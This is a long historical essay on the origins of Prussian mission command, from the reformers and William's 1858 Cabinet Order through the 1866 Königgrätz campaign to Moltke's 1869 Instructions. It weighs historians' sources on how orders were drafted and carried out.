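In 1824 the divisions lost their general staff officers. Many regimental officers, and some people in government, thought the staff unnecessary and over-intellectual, and there were repeated rounds of cuts. The loss damaged Scharnhorst's arrangement for spreading a common way of thinking, because a division's commander no longer had an officer beside him who had trained with the people writing his orders.

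Schooling went out of fashion too. Officers made a show of being uneducated in imitation of Blücher, whom the Russians had nicknamed "Marshal Forward" for his aggression. They overlooked that Blücher had begged to have the army's best-educated officer at his side. Field Marshal Wrangel, who had driven the Prussian National Assembly out of Berlin in 1848, was still making a show of being uneducated in the 1850s.

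The drill regulations moved in the same direction. The 1847 version had nearly twice as many pages as the 1812 version, and Sonnenberger judges it a step backwards because it tied the use of troops to more detailed and mechanical forms. Hugo von Freytag-Loringhoven, who headed the general staff's historical section, complained in 1906 of an addiction to parades during the long peace. He found relapses even after the wars of 1866 and 1870, so peace cannot have been the only cause.

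Sonnenberger thinks politics also held back the army's professional development, through the quarrel between the crown and the democrats. The revolution of 1848 made it plain to everyone that the army supported royal power. Conservative officers used dismissals, transfers and courts of honour to push out colleagues who sympathised with the revolution. Junior officers who saw this had good reason to keep independent opinions to themselves.

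Some of the reformers' work survived. The army kept its staff, its advanced school for officers and its entrance examinations. The 1847 regulations also kept the old chapter on skirmishing, which stayed unchanged until 1867. So for more than half a century the army kept printing that skirmishers needed their own judgement, in a book that otherwise prescribed exactly how everyone should move.

### The Cabinet Order of 16 December 1858

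In 1858 Prince William, the future king and emperor, became regent for his ailing brother Frederick William IV. He opened what Prussians called the "New Era" with a programme of military reform, and appointed a fairly junior major-general, Albrecht von Roon, to lead the army's reorganisation. Most of the public argument was about money, and William's attempt to force a huge military spending bill through parliament set off a constitutional crisis.

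Stahel, following the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, describes Roon as a military scholar who was interested in peacetime training and wanted to make the army less rigid by encouraging officers to think and act independently. William's Cabinet Order of 16 December 1858 made that aim an instruction from the head of state. Admirers later called the order the "Magna Charta of Independence".

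The order was aimed at superiors who step in too soon. William's first reason was morale, since constant correction takes away an officer's love of the service and his joy in it. He also warned that under such a superior "the necessary training of independence and the development of individuality become impossible". Officers who are never allowed to finish a job their own way do not learn how to start one alone.

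William's remaining reason was that a general who keeps interfering becomes one-sided and stays stuck in his previous post when he should be training for a higher one. A newly promoted brigade commander who spends his mornings correcting a colonel's battalion drill, for example, is doing work he already knows. He learns nothing about handling a brigade, and the colonel learns nothing about handling a regiment. William called this an "evil" and made it the generals' duty to oppose it vigorously.

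The extract that Stahel translates protects a captain's freedom to train his company in his own way. It does not cover how to word an order in battle, whether to tell a subordinate the purpose of his task, or when he may depart from his instructions. Freedom of method is only half of Auftragstaktik. A subordinate also needs to know his superior's purpose, because without it he may choose a good method and still do the wrong thing.

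William could forbid generals to interfere, but he could not make captains show initiative by decree. Even the generals found it hard to stop interfering. Nearly fifty years later, after the German army had won three wars, Spohn was still warning against "premature interference" and repeated corrections in *Learning the Art of Command*. He thought they made officers hesitate and eventually destroyed their joy in taking responsibility.

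### Prince Friedrich Karl and III Corps

The order needed generals who would apply it, and William's nephew Prince Friedrich Karl, whom Roon had tutored some fifteen years before, was keen to. Born in 1828 (*Prinz Friedrich Karl von Preussen*, ed. Foerster, 1910), the prince was still a young man when he took the new policy to III Corps, which he commanded and meant to prepare for war. In his instructions he asked for decisive officers who took the initiative and thought before acting on their own responsibility. Stahel reports that the officers seem to have responded well.

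Friedrich Karl then wrote an essay, "On the origin and development of the Prussian officer spirit, its manifestations and effects". He claimed that Prussian officers had developed unusual independence from their superiors and a willingness to accept responsibility, "like in no other army". He sounds slightly surprised by this in Stahel's translation: "Where else would you be allowed to do that, but that's how it is."

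In the essay, Friedrich Karl tells of a senior general who rebuked an officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general said the king had made the man a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. (The German "Stabsoffizier" usually means any officer from major upwards, so the man may not have belonged to the general staff.) Friedrich Karl does not explain what the order was or what harm came of obeying it, so the story does not show where the limits of disobedience lay. It shows only that a Prussian prince thought it worth repeating with approval.

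Friedrich Karl also applied the idea to battle as well as training. He wrote that the officers' outlook had an undeniable influence on Prussian tactics, because such men would not tolerate the "rules and schemes" of the Russians, Austrians and English. In his view, the Prussians gave "the individual's genius" more freedom. William's order had not extended the idea to battle, at least in the part that Stahel gives.

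The essay is only partly reliable as evidence of what the army was like. Its author was a corps commander praising a policy he had applied himself in his own officer corps, and his remarks about foreign armies show a patriot's bias. Stahel warns that the old rigid system survived in many respects into the 1860s, and that Prussian officers' training and narrow traditions left them little room for discretion, so III Corps may have been well ahead of the rest of the army.

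### The dispute over origins

Robert Citino, an American historian of the German army, makes the boldest claim about the age of Auftragstaktik. As Stahel summarises him, Citino sees an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to the end of the Second World War. Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, also traces it to the seventeenth century. He adds that Frederick the Great ordered the practice on the battlefield and that Moltke first put it into words in 1858. An article on HistoryNet about the campaigns of the Great Elector, who ruled Brandenburg-Prussia from 1640 to 1688, likens the army's origins to a childhood that shapes the adult.

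There are old stories of Prussian generals who used their own judgement. At Zorndorf in 1758, Frederick's cavalry commander, Seydlitz, held back when the king wanted him to attack. He is supposed to have replied that the king could have his head after the battle, but that he needed it during the battle to serve the king. Late in the afternoon he charged at the right moment and saved the battle, and Frederick thanked him for the victory.

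But a king can forgive a brilliant general after a victory without adopting command by intent, which requires superiors to deliberately leave room for ordinary officers, as well as brilliant ones, to use their own judgement. Frederick's tactics worked against this. *Soldatische Subjektivität zwischen Kontrolle und Eigensinn*, a German study of the soldier's own judgement, describes the linear tactics of his day as a machine model, in which the whole force was supposed to move as one body under its commander. Frederick could often manage this because his armies were small. Sonnenberger puts the largest he led in a single battle at about 60,000 men and the typical one at 20,000 to 37,000.

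Citino's own account of Jena, which Sonnenberger quotes, is another problem for the idea of an unbroken tradition of independence in the Prussian army, because it shows little sign of independence that day. Citino describes a Prussian division halting to form line within range of the French skirmishers, "solemnly, as if on the parade ground", and presents the scene as the passing of one military era into another.

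The common account, which starts in 1806, is considerably better supported. The defeat is weak evidence for it, because senior commanders were responsible for most of the fatal delays. Scharnhorst's demand for independent action within limits is much stronger evidence, as is Gneisenau's reputation for issuing directives. Yorck's published chapter on skirmishing also provided for soldiers using their own judgement.

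The main objection to tracing William's order to the reformers is the gap between 1815 and 1858. A lieutenant who was twenty at Waterloo was sixty-three when William issued the order. By then nearly everyone who had learned to command under Gneisenau had retired or died, and the divisions had spent decades without the staff officers who might have passed on the reformers' habits. The order is itself evidence that those habits had not survived, since William would not otherwise have needed to call premature interference an evil and tell his generals to fight it.

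Sonnenberger says that he works backward from Moltke's instructions and the later regulations, which he treats as the result of changes that began after 1806. This method is good at finding precursors, but it can make an interrupted development look continuous. The common account may also contain some wishful thinking. Schoy and Sonnenberger wrote as serving German officers, and Schoy notes that today's German army traces its tradition to Scharnhorst. It would suit that army if its best-known principle of command also went back to him.

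Even so, Moltke's career shows that some of the reformers' influence lasted. Schoy calls him the first chief of the general staff whom the army had selected, educated and trained under Scharnhorst's reforms, though Moltke's first training was at a cadet academy in Copenhagen. He joined the Prussian army in 1822 and entered the war academy the following year. Clausewitz was its director at the time, but he gave no lectures and the two men never got to know each other. So no reformer taught Moltke the doctrine in person. He got his education and career from institutions the reformers had founded, at a time when the rest of the army thought little of such an education or career.

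Leistenschneider, whose 2002 book Stahel regards as the first truly scholarly treatment of the subject, thinks Scharnhorst's reforms provided an intellectual climate and a starting point for later ideas but did not directly produce Auftragstaktik. He traces the practice itself to the order of 1858 and the generals who took it seriously. He has more definite evidence for this than there is for the earlier dates, including a dated instruction from the ruler, a corps that applied it, and an essay by the corps commander describing the result.

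His date has weaknesses too. The part of the order that Stahel quotes is about training and does not mention the commander's purpose. Friedrich Karl's title refers to the "origin and development" of the officers' spirit, which suggests that the spirit was not new. He may have thought an old quality was coming back into favour. The order also does little to explain Moltke, who had headed the general staff since 1857. Muth's evidence for 1858 is a separate event, the annual staff war games, where the length and detail of the written orders appalled Moltke. He objected to how officers drafted orders for large forces, while William objected to how generals treated regiments and companies in peacetime.

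These were different faults, and the remedies probably had different sources. Moltke's remedy owed a lot to the staff and schools that Scharnhorst had built. The best available starting date for an army-wide rule that superiors should leave their subordinates alone is 1858. A seventeenth-century origin has the least support of the three, although stories like Seydlitz's may have made it easier for later officers to believe that independence was a Prussian virtue.

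We can't tell from these dates how many officers behaved in the new way. Ångström (2025), in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a Swedish review of Sigg's study, describes command by intent as a cherished concept, wrapped in myth and surprisingly poorly supported. He points out that we do not know how far the German armed forces practised it even in the 1930s and 1940s. The evidence for the Prussian army of 1858 is thinner still, and most of it comes from people who wanted the change to succeed.

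## The campaign in Bohemia, 1866

In 1866, eight years after William told his generals to stop interfering with the officers below them, Prussia went to war with Austria over the leadership of Germany. The decisive campaign took place in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Prussian troops crossed the mountains into Bohemia in late June and beat the main Austrian army near the fortress of Königgrätz on 3 July.

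*Bohemia. 1866* (Malcolm, 1912) counts 278,600 Prussians on the southern frontier against 271,000 Austrians and Saxons. Frederick the Great's largest army in a single battle had been less than a quarter the size of this Prussian force. Crown Prince Frederick William led the Second Army, about 115,000 men. His cousin Friedrich Karl, who had applied the policy of 1858 in III Corps, led the First Army, about 93,000 men. From 19 June he also directed the Army of the Elbe, about 46,000 men under General Herwarth von Bittenfeld. Most of the remaining troops belonged to a reserve corps. William, now king, was commander-in-chief, but Moltke drafted the orders and the king approved them.

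### Five railways

In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of 2 April 1866, Moltke estimated that Prussia could move its army to the Saxon and Bohemian border on five railway lines in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men. Moltke therefore wanted the king to decide on war before Austria did, and if possible at once. He worried more about Bavaria's railway than its soldiers, because the line through Regensburg, Pilsen and Prague could save the Austrians about 15 days.

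William still hoped to avoid a war. He mobilised the army in stages between 3 and 12 May, after the Austrians had begun to mobilise, so Prussia had to use its railways to make up the lost time.

One corps took nine to twelve days to move along a single railway line, whatever the distance, as Wilkinson explains in *The Brain of an Army*, a British account of the Prussian general staff. Moltke had eight and a half corps to send against Austria and Saxony. Only two through lines ran to Görlitz, the best place to shield Berlin from, so gathering the whole force there would have taken five and a half to seven weeks. Over five lines, the same corps needed 15 to 20 days. The Prussians moved 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 vehicles in 21 days.

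Food was another reason to keep the corps apart. The staff had prepared no supply depots on the frontier, and the country around Görlitz could feed a large army for only a few days. An army massed there would starve before it fought if the king went on negotiating for weeks.

The disadvantage was that the five railway lines reached the frontier at towns far apart, which left the armies on a very wide front. They then had to close up on foot.

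| Date | Position of the Prussian armies | Approximate width of front |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Where the trains had left them | 276 miles |
| 8 June | After marches along the frontier | 156 miles |
| 25 June | Entering Bohemia | 100 miles |
| Evening of 2 July | A short day's march apart | 23 miles |

On 11 June Berlin obtained a copy of the Austrian order of battle and learned that almost the whole enemy army was in Moravia, to the south-east, from where it could invade Silesia. The Crown Prince had asked to move towards the river Neisse to protect Breslau, and Moltke now let him. The move lengthened the front again by widening the gap between the two main armies, and it brought the Second Army within six marches of a much larger force. Malcolm calls the move a grave blunder. He thinks Moltke escaped the consequences because the Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, had no plan to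 attack.

### Apart until the battle

Moltke could have united the armies in Prussia before invading, but that would have taken time and left part of the kingdom unprotected. The combined army would also have had to enter Bohemia by a few mountain roads, in columns so long that the men at the back would have been days away from any fight at the front.

So he planned for the armies to meet inside enemy territory, which many observers considered reckless. Friedrich Engels, in *Notes on the War in Germany No. IV*, imagined a young Prussian officer proposing such a plan in an examination. The examiner would have said that it broke the first two laws of strategy, the first being never to divide troops so that they cannot support each other. The *Manchester Guardian* printed the article on 3 July, the day of the battle.

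Engels had a good point, since Benedek stood between the two Prussian forces and could in principle crush one before the other arrived. Moltke answered that a general in the middle needs enough room to march against one enemy while the other is still several days away. Once both are close, an army that attacks one has the other on its flank or at its back. The plan was therefore most dangerous at the start, while the Second Army was coming through the passes, and became safer as the two forces advanced.

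By 30 June the armies were close enough to join, but Moltke kept them a short march apart. The Prussian official history, which Malcolm treats as stating Moltke's own view here, explains that a united army would have to divide again to get round the flank of an enemy too strong to attack from the front. Two armies already a day's march apart could attack the front and the flank without that delay, and if Benedek attacked either, the other could strike his flank.

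### The telegram of 22 June

While the two armies waited on the frontier, Moltke could reach their headquarters from Berlin by telegraph. On 22 June he wired the king's order to Görlitz and Neisse, directing both armies to enter Bohemia and "to seek to unite in the direction of Gitschin", a small town nearer to either of them than to the main Austrian camps.

Moltke prescribed no roads or dates. He did not tell the princes where the Austrians were, or what to do if Benedek attacked one army before the other could help. He also did not state the purpose of uniting, which was to beat the main Austrian army with nearly all of Prussia's forces.

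He supplied some of this in a fuller message the same day. He explained that Gitschin was not a fixed meeting place and that much would depend on later events. For Friedrich Karl, he added that the weaker Second Army had the hard task of getting out of the mountains, so the First Army must "shorten the crisis" by advancing quickly. The telegram contained only a directive. With this addition, Friedrich Karl also knew why speed mattered and could work out that a slow, safe advance would defeat the purpose.

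The prince advanced slowly all the same. His army reached Reichenberg on 25 June without meeting resistance, and early on 27 June his troops captured a river crossing at Podol that opened the shortest road to Gitschin, but they did not fight their way into the town until the night of 29 June. Wilkinson calls his movements timid and methodical. On 29 June Moltke telegraphed from Berlin that the king expected the First Army to hurry and relieve the Second. He repeated the purpose of the original order and still left the choice of roads to the prince.

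The Second Army had meanwhile come through three passes, 15 to 20 miles apart, and its columns could not help one another on the way. On 27 June the Austrians beat its I Corps at Trautenau, while General von Steinmetz's V Corps won at Nachod. Steinmetz prepared to attack again the next day at Skalitz, expecting a large part of the Guard Corps to join him. Just before the attack the Crown Prince sent word that he could spare only a cavalry brigade, but Steinmetz went ahead anyway. He had left General von Hoffmann, who commanded an attached brigade, free to join the fight when he thought it necessary. Hoffmann sent two battalions forward early, when the leading troops badly needed them.

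Other advantages did much to help this independence succeed. The Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle, the needle-gun, while the Austrians had muzzle-loaders, and Malcolm thinks this difference alone decided many of the fights. Benedek, the Austrian commander, had three corps within a few miles of Skalitz, facing one Prussian corps and a brigade, but he ordered his corps to retreat.

### Where the wires ended

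The telegraph was much less useful once the armies were moving. On 30 June the Crown Prince knew only that the First Army had passed Turnau, although it had taken Gitschin the night before. The two armies made direct contact that day when Friedrich Karl's dragoons rode across country to Arnau and found the advance guard of I Corps.

The king and Moltke left Berlin by train that morning. From the station at Kohlfurt they telegraphed the Second Army to hold its ground on the upper Elbe and the First Army to push on towards Königgrätz. According to Malcolm, both princes had anticipated these instructions almost exactly. The king learned of the victory at Gitschin only when he reached Reichenberg.

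The Prussians also had little news of the enemy to send by telegraph. They kept most of their cavalry behind the infantry and lost touch with the Austrians after Gitschin. For much of 2 July the two sides' outposts stood within four and a half miles of each other, and neither army knew that the other was there in strength.

### The night of 2 July

On the afternoon of 2 July the king's headquarters arrived in Gitschin. Friedrich Karl was at Kamenitz, six or seven miles to the east, and the Crown Prince was at Königinhof, about 22 miles from Gitschin. Moltke supposed that Benedek had withdrawn behind the Elbe, between the fortresses of Josefstadt and Königgrätz. He ordered the armies to reconnoitre on 3 July and otherwise rest, while he decided whether to attack that position from two sides or march round it. In case he was wrong, he also ordered the First Army to attack at once, in the greatest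 possible strength, if it found large enemy forces on the near side of the Elbe.

Between six and seven in the evening, officers whom Friedrich Karl had sent towards Königgrätz returned to Kamenitz. Austrian cavalry had chased some of them hard. They had found Austrian camps along the Bistritz, a brook about seven miles west of the Elbe. Prisoners and sightings suggested that there were at least four corps. The prince concluded that Benedek meant to attack him in the morning, and decided to attack first.

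At nine he issued his orders in eleven numbered paragraphs, which gave each division a place and usually an hour. Most divisions were to be in position by two or three in the morning. At 9.45 he wrote to the Crown Prince, asking him to bring the Guard Corps or more across the Elbe to protect the First Army's left flank. He also sent his chief of staff, General von Voigts-Rhetz, to tell the king.

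Voigts-Rhetz reached Gitschin at eleven. The king was going to bed and sent him on to Moltke, who was to come to the king at any hour if the news required a new decision. Moltke heard the report and saw that a flank guard would not be enough. He went to the king's bedside and proposed sending both armies against the Austrians, whether the whole enemy army was there or only part of it. The king agreed.

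Moltke's note to the Crown Prince left at midnight. It gave the enemy's reported strength, about three corps that might be reinforced, and the First Army's positions. Moltke told him to move "with all your forces" against the right flank of the expected Austrian advance and to come into action as soon as possible. The afternoon's orders no longer applied. Moltke did not say which roads to take or which corps should lead.

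He sent two copies by different routes. One went through Friedrich Karl's headquarters at Kamenitz. The king's aide-de-camp, Lieutenant-Colonel Count Finckenstein, took the other directly to Königinhof, riding in the dark and rain over roads he did not know. Finckenstein also carried a note for General von Bonin, whose I Corps lay on his route. Bonin was to assemble his corps and wait for the Crown Prince's orders, but to act on his own if circumstances required it.

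Friedrich Karl's letter reached Königinhof first, at about two. The Crown Prince was asleep, and his chief of staff, General von Blumenthal, was on his way back from Gitschin, which he had evidently left before Voigts-Rhetz arrived. The letter lay unopened until Blumenthal came in at three. Without waking the Crown Prince, he answered that the Second Army had its own reconnaissances to carry out. Malcolm calls this a flat and not very polite refusal. In other accounts he offered I Corps and the reserve cavalry, but Friedrich Karl had already written that he could not count on I Corps because it was too far away.

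The officer carrying this answer met Finckenstein just outside Königinhof. They compared messages and rode back together, and Moltke's order reached the Crown Prince's headquarters at four. At five Blumenthal issued an army order of about twenty lines. He told the corps that they were marching to support the First Army and gave each its route in about two lines.

### Nine or ten hours

From these times one can work out the order cycle, starting when the scouts' reports reached Friedrich Karl.

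| Stage | Clock time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Karl decides and issues his orders | 6–7 p.m. to 9 p.m. | 2 to 3 hours |
| The news reaches the king's headquarters | 9 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 2 hours |
| Moltke and the king decide, and the order leaves | 11 p.m. to midnight | 1 hour |
| Finckenstein rides to Königinhof | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 4 hours |
| **Order cycle** | | **9 to 10 hours** |
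| Blumenthal writes the army order | 4 a.m. to 5 a.m. | 1 hour |
| The Second Army marches and begins its main attack | 5 a.m. to noon | 7 hours |

The Second Army attacked 17 or 18 hours after the scouts' report, and Moltke and the king took one of those hours to decide. They could decide so quickly because the king listened to one adviser. Moltke later wrote to Wilkinson that nobody called a council of war in 1866 or in 1870–71. In October 1806, the day before the battle of Jena, a council of war had decided to divide the Prussian army.

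The ride to the Crown Prince was slow, at about five and a half miles an hour, but hard to avoid without a telegraph line. The four or five hours the news took to get from Kamenitz to Gitschin are harder to excuse, because a rider who left at seven could have reached Moltke soon after eight. If the decision had still taken an hour and the ride to the Crown Prince four, he would have had his order soon after one, almost three hours earlier than he did.

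Moltke did not try to hold back Friedrich Karl's attack until the Second Army was near. Malcolm thinks this restraint showed Moltke's greatness almost as much as the order did, and the timing of the orders supports this view. The prince's nine o'clock orders reached the most distant divisions of the Army of the Elbe at half past two, and those divisions had to march at three. A countermand sent from Gitschin at midnight would probably have reached them after they had set off, and might have stopped some divisions while others went on to fight.

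Even the prince's timetable slipped during the night. The 5th Division received its order at 1.30, the time it was supposed to start, and arrived after six instead of at three. Most of the First Army was nevertheless in place soon after dawn.

### The battle

Benedek was waiting on the hills behind the Bistritz with his whole army, eight corps including the Saxons. Until the Second Army arrived, about 124,000 Prussians faced some 206,000 men. The First Army crossed the brook during the morning, but by eleven massed Austrian guns had stopped it on the far side, and officers around the king discussed a retreat.

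On the left, General von Fransecky's 7th Division had orders to join the battle as circumstances required. Fransecky attacked into a wood called the Swiepwald, where his 14 battalions ended up fighting about 40 Austrian ones. The division lost ground for three hours and held only the northern edge of the wood. But the attack had drawn in two Austrian corps, IV and II, which Benedek had meant to guard his right flank. They were facing west towards Fransecky when the Crown Prince approached from the north.

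Some of the Crown Prince's officers had not waited for orders. General von Alvensleben, with the advance guard of the Guard Corps, heard the guns at eight and set off, informing his corps commander and sending word to Fransecky that he was coming. The commander of VI Corps turned both his divisions towards the sound of the firing. From a hill near Choteborek the Crown Prince could follow the battle by its smoke, and he directed his divisions towards a clump of trees on the heights of Horenowes, which they could steer by even when they lost sight of one another.

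At about noon the Guard attacked Horenowes and VI Corps came in on its left. Around the same time Benedek received a telegram warning him that the Second Army was approaching, but its guns were already firing into his flank. Prussian messages also arrived late. The aide the Crown Prince sent to announce his arrival took a long detour over bad roads and reached the king late in the afternoon. Friedrich Karl learned that help had come when he saw gun flashes on the heights.

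The Guard took Chlum before three o'clock. The village stood at the centre of the Austrian position and had a garrison of one battalion. Benedek could hardly believe the news and rode over to see for himself, and Prussian fire hit several of his escort. At half past three the king ordered the First Army forward along its whole front, but the Austrians had already begun to retreat.

Moltke had based his order on the mistaken beliefs that Benedek was advancing and that perhaps three corps stood behind the Bistritz. The order was still sound, because attacking the Austrian right with every available man made sense whether Benedek was attacking or defending, and made more sense if his whole army was there. It also depended on Benedek staying roughly where he was for most of a day, which he did.

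### Did the princes win it or nearly lose it?

One reading credits the victory to commanders who could act independently. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) argues that Moltke was the first to see that one man at a central point could no longer direct a whole army, and that he applied this successfully in 1866. Wilkinson's evidence also supports this reading, since he finds only five short orders on record from the king's headquarters between 21 June and the battle. The best support comes from 30 June, when both princes did what the Kohlfurt telegram required before they had received it.

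Robert Citino and others hold the opposite view, that the army commanders ignored or misunderstood Moltke and nearly lost the battle. Much of the case for this view comes from Malcolm's account. Malcolm thinks even the army commanders did not understand Moltke's system at the time, and he quotes the French general Henri Bonnal's judgment that Moltke's midnight order saved the First Army from a decisive defeat. Under Friedrich Karl's plan, nine divisions would have attacked the entire Austrian army while the Second Army only protected their flank.

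"Misunderstood" seems fairer than "ignored" for 2 July. Friedrich Karl had an order to attack if he found the enemy in front of the Elbe, and he reported what he was doing, though late. But in his order that afternoon, Moltke had mentioned a converging attack by both armies and asked for the greatest possible strength. The prince knew this and still treated his cousin's 115,000 men as a flank guard.

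Blumenthal's refusal is a different kind of failure. He kept to his orders for 3 July from the king's headquarters even after reading that large enemy forces stood at Sadowa, on the Bistritz. He had come from Gitschin only that night, which probably made him more confident that his orders were up to date. Bernadotte had made a similar mistake in 1806, when he trusted Napoleon's assessment of the enemy over a report from the field.

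Bonnal may exaggerate when he says that the Prussians would have met disaster without the midnight order. Benedek had no plan to attack, and Prussian infantry with needle-guns were hard to dislodge from woods and villages. Without the Second Army, Friedrich Karl would more likely have been repulsed with heavy losses than have lost his army. A repulse could still have lost Prussia the campaign by giving the Austrians time to recover.

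On balance, the first reading fits the campaign as a whole better, and the second fits the night before the battle better. The princes' independence let two armies cross the mountains and come within a day's march of each other with very few orders. On the night of 2 July, it also led to two decisions, one to attack and one to stay away, that would have left the First Army fighting alone. Only the king's headquarters could bring the two armies together. One note was enough because it gave the Crown Prince a task and left the rest to him.

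Lower commanders used their freedom unevenly. Alvensleben marched when he heard the guns. Bonin had Moltke's written permission to act on his own but did not set off until half past nine, later than any other corps commander in the Second Army.

The Austrians had independent commanders too. Late in the morning Benedek ordered IV Corps back from the Swiepwald to its assigned place. Its commander thought he was winning and asked to attack instead, and Benedek had to repeat the order. By the time the corps moved, the guns of the Crown Prince's Second Army were in range. The commander's request was sensible, given that he did not know this army was coming. Benedek's orders for the battle had told IV Corps which hills to occupy, but not that it would be guarding the flank against the Second Army.

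## Moltke's Instructions of 1869

Some Prussian commanders in the war of 1866 had not understood how Moltke meant to direct them. In July 1868 he gave the king a memorandum on the army's mistakes in that war, and on 24 June 1869 the army issued the Instructions for Large Unit Commanders, which grew out of the memorandum. Moltke wrote the Instructions for generals and their staffs. They cover orders, reports, marches, battle and the use of infantry, cavalry and artillery, and for about seventy years they shaped how German officers learned to lead large forces.

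Moltke begins with the commander's character, writing that in war "the qualities of character weigh more heavily than those of reason" (Daniel Hughes's translation). A senior commander has to make his hardest decisions when he is tired and under strain, and his reports may be incomplete, contradictory or missing. He cannot wait until he knows enough, because he may never. His subordinates will be in the same position, and much of Moltke's advice on orders follows from this.

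### How much to order

Moltke advises a commander to order no more than he must, and to avoid giving orders for situations he cannot foresee. Detailed orders that reach far ahead are rarely carried out in full, because the situation changes first. The commander then has to change them, and Rosseels reports Moltke's warning that repeated changes confuse and demoralise the troops.

Long orders have another fault, even when the situation does not change. Moltke argues that if a commander orders a great deal, his subordinates may carry out the one essential thing only incidentally, or not at all. Suppose a corps order gives march times, the place of the baggage, the route for the ammunition wagons and, in its ninth paragraph, a bridge that the corps must hold. A division commander who is short of time and men cannot do all of it, and he cannot tell from the order which parts he can leave undone.

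Moltke also thought that a general who intervenes in person gains much less than he expects, because he takes over someone else's work, loses most of that man's help, and takes on more duties than he can perform. A Prussian corps had two infantry divisions and about 24 battalions, so a general who directed the battalions himself had about 24 infantry commanders to instruct instead of two.

Orders should be shorter and more general the higher the headquarters that issues them. Each headquarters on the way down adds the precision its own subordinates need, and spoken commands supply the last details. The main reason is that an order from a higher headquarters travels further and covers more ground, so more of its detail is likely to be wrong when it arrives. The officers below also know more about the roads and the enemy in front of them. In 1866 Moltke's midnight note to the Crown Prince named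 no roads, and Blumenthal added a route for each corps five hours later.

According to Rosseels, commanders above the corps work mostly through directives, while those below it give definite orders that fix times, places and the coordination between units. Moltke wanted these orders to be simple as well. The Instructions therefore give freedom mainly to generals. The army extended the principle to junior leaders in its later drill regulations.

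### Purpose and reports

Moltke expected every headquarters to learn what the one above it intended, but he did not want commanders simply to repeat their superiors' instructions to the units below. A corps commander who copies the army's order to his divisions tells them about the whole operation but not what each has to do. If he passes on only their tasks, they cannot adjust when the tasks stop making sense. He has to work out what the army's purpose requires of his corps, then explain both the purpose and the corps's part in it.

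Moltke wrote that the more closely higher and lower leaders agreed in their view of the situation, the more easily and correctly they would understand every order. He therefore asked commanders to keep reassessing their own position and their neighbour's, and to stay in touch with the neighbour as well as the superior. Reports were as much a part of the method as short orders. A late report from Friedrich Karl's staff on the evening before Königgrätz had shown the problems that delay could cause.

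Moltke sent selected young staff officers to the front to observe and report back, so that he did not have to rely only on what his subordinates chose to tell him. Later writers call this practice the "directed telescope". Rosseels sees in it the friction between delegating and keeping control. A commander who leaves the method to his subordinates has more need to know what they are doing, and an observer who only reports does not take any decisions away from them. But a general who knows that an officer from the king's headquarters is watching him may feel less free to act than his orders allow.

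### When no order comes

Moltke says what applies when nobody has given an order. The order of battle stands, so each unit still belongs to the superior it had before. If the chain of command breaks, everyone has a duty to restore it, above all the leaders of small detachments. They should return to the fight and place themselves under the nearest superior rather than let others search for them.

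This is a more restrained kind of initiative than the later reputation of Auftragstaktik suggests, because the lost officer must first find someone to obey. Moltke was also wary of forces that commanders improvised from pieces of different units, because such a force has no staff of its own. But he thought it absurd to wait for orders when nobody could give them, and expected an officer in that position to act as his superior would have wished. Rosseels finds little other guidance on initiative except Moltke's view that it was every leader's duty.

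J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and military writer, accused Moltke of giving up a commander's responsibility. Rosseels rejects the charge, pointing out that Moltke thought a commander should command and prevent events from taking their own course. The midnight order of 2 July 1866 supports Rosseels, since Moltke overrode his own instructions of that afternoon as soon as he saw that they were inadequate. A weaker version of Fuller's complaint is harder to answer. "Order only what is necessary" is good advice for a general who already knows what is necessary, but it gives a less gifted one little help in recognising it.

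### The rule of 1858

Moltke had held the central idea of the instructions since at least 1858. According to Muth's article in The Strategy Bridge, he told his officers after that year's staff war games that an order should as a rule contain only what the subordinate needs to reach his goals but cannot determine for himself. Muth calls this the clearest definition of mission command and notes that the idea reappeared in the German army's leadership manual about seventy years later.

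The sentence is hard to trace back to Moltke. Muth takes it from page 23 of an essay by the historian Lothar Burchardt, but Muth's bibliography places that essay on pages 45 to 71, so at least one of the references is wrong. There is better evidence from the same year in *Moltke's Tactical Problems from 1858 to 1882*, a collection of the exercises he set for general staff officers, which the staff published after his death. A note to the sixth problem contains nearly the same rule.

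In that problem, a western corps of 25 battalions has crossed the river Oder at Frankfurt. An eastern division stands in front of it at Kunersdorf, and two more have arrived further back at Drossen. The western general must bring on a battle, cut the enemy off from the road to Posen in the east, and press him against the marshes of the Warthe. The officer solving the problem must write the general's order for the next day.

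In his note, Moltke tells the writer of the order to send the same text to all three divisions and the advance guard. The order must show the general's intention clearly but leave out anything the commanders carrying it out can arrange themselves. It must also leave out the reasons. If the writer thinks they are needed, he should put them in the margin or send them separately.

The seventh problem shows why an order has to include the general's intention. Moltke now puts the officer on the eastern side, where a report comes in from Kunersdorf that the enemy is firing on the front with 24 guns but holding back his infantry. Other enemy columns have appeared at the edge of the forest on the left flank, where the division has so far kept them from coming out. A western commander at the front who knew only that he was to attack might have sent in his infantry at once. If he had succeeded, he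 could have driven the eastern division back towards Posen before the flanking columns arrived, which was the opposite of what his general wanted.

Moltke wanted orders to state the intention but not the reasons. By reasons he seems to have meant the general's case for his plan, such as why he chose that flank or which reports he believed. A division commander needs to know that the enemy must not reach Posen, but he can act on this without following the argument. When Moltke ordered the invasion of Bohemia, he likewise sent a bare telegram first and gave his reasons in a separate message.

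Both versions of the 1858 rule come from other people's publications, and Rosseels warns that the German staff college probably edited some of Moltke's works after his death, partly to add the officer corps' general view of tactics. The Second World War destroyed many of the originals. But the note is tied to a particular exercise and makes an awkward point about reasons, which later admirers had no motive to invent, so it is good evidence that Moltke was teaching the rule before he had directed a war.

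### The essay of 1871

In his 1871 essay "On Strategy," Moltke wrote that no plan can reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force," in the translation by Hughes and Harry Bell. The best-known remark attributed to him, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is a less careful version, which the quotation collection WIST traces to this essay.

Moltke argued that a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what will follow. A general who wins may be free to advance, while one who loses may have to save his army. Either must base his next strategic decision on the result. This is how Moltke understood Napoleon's claim never to have had a plan of operations.

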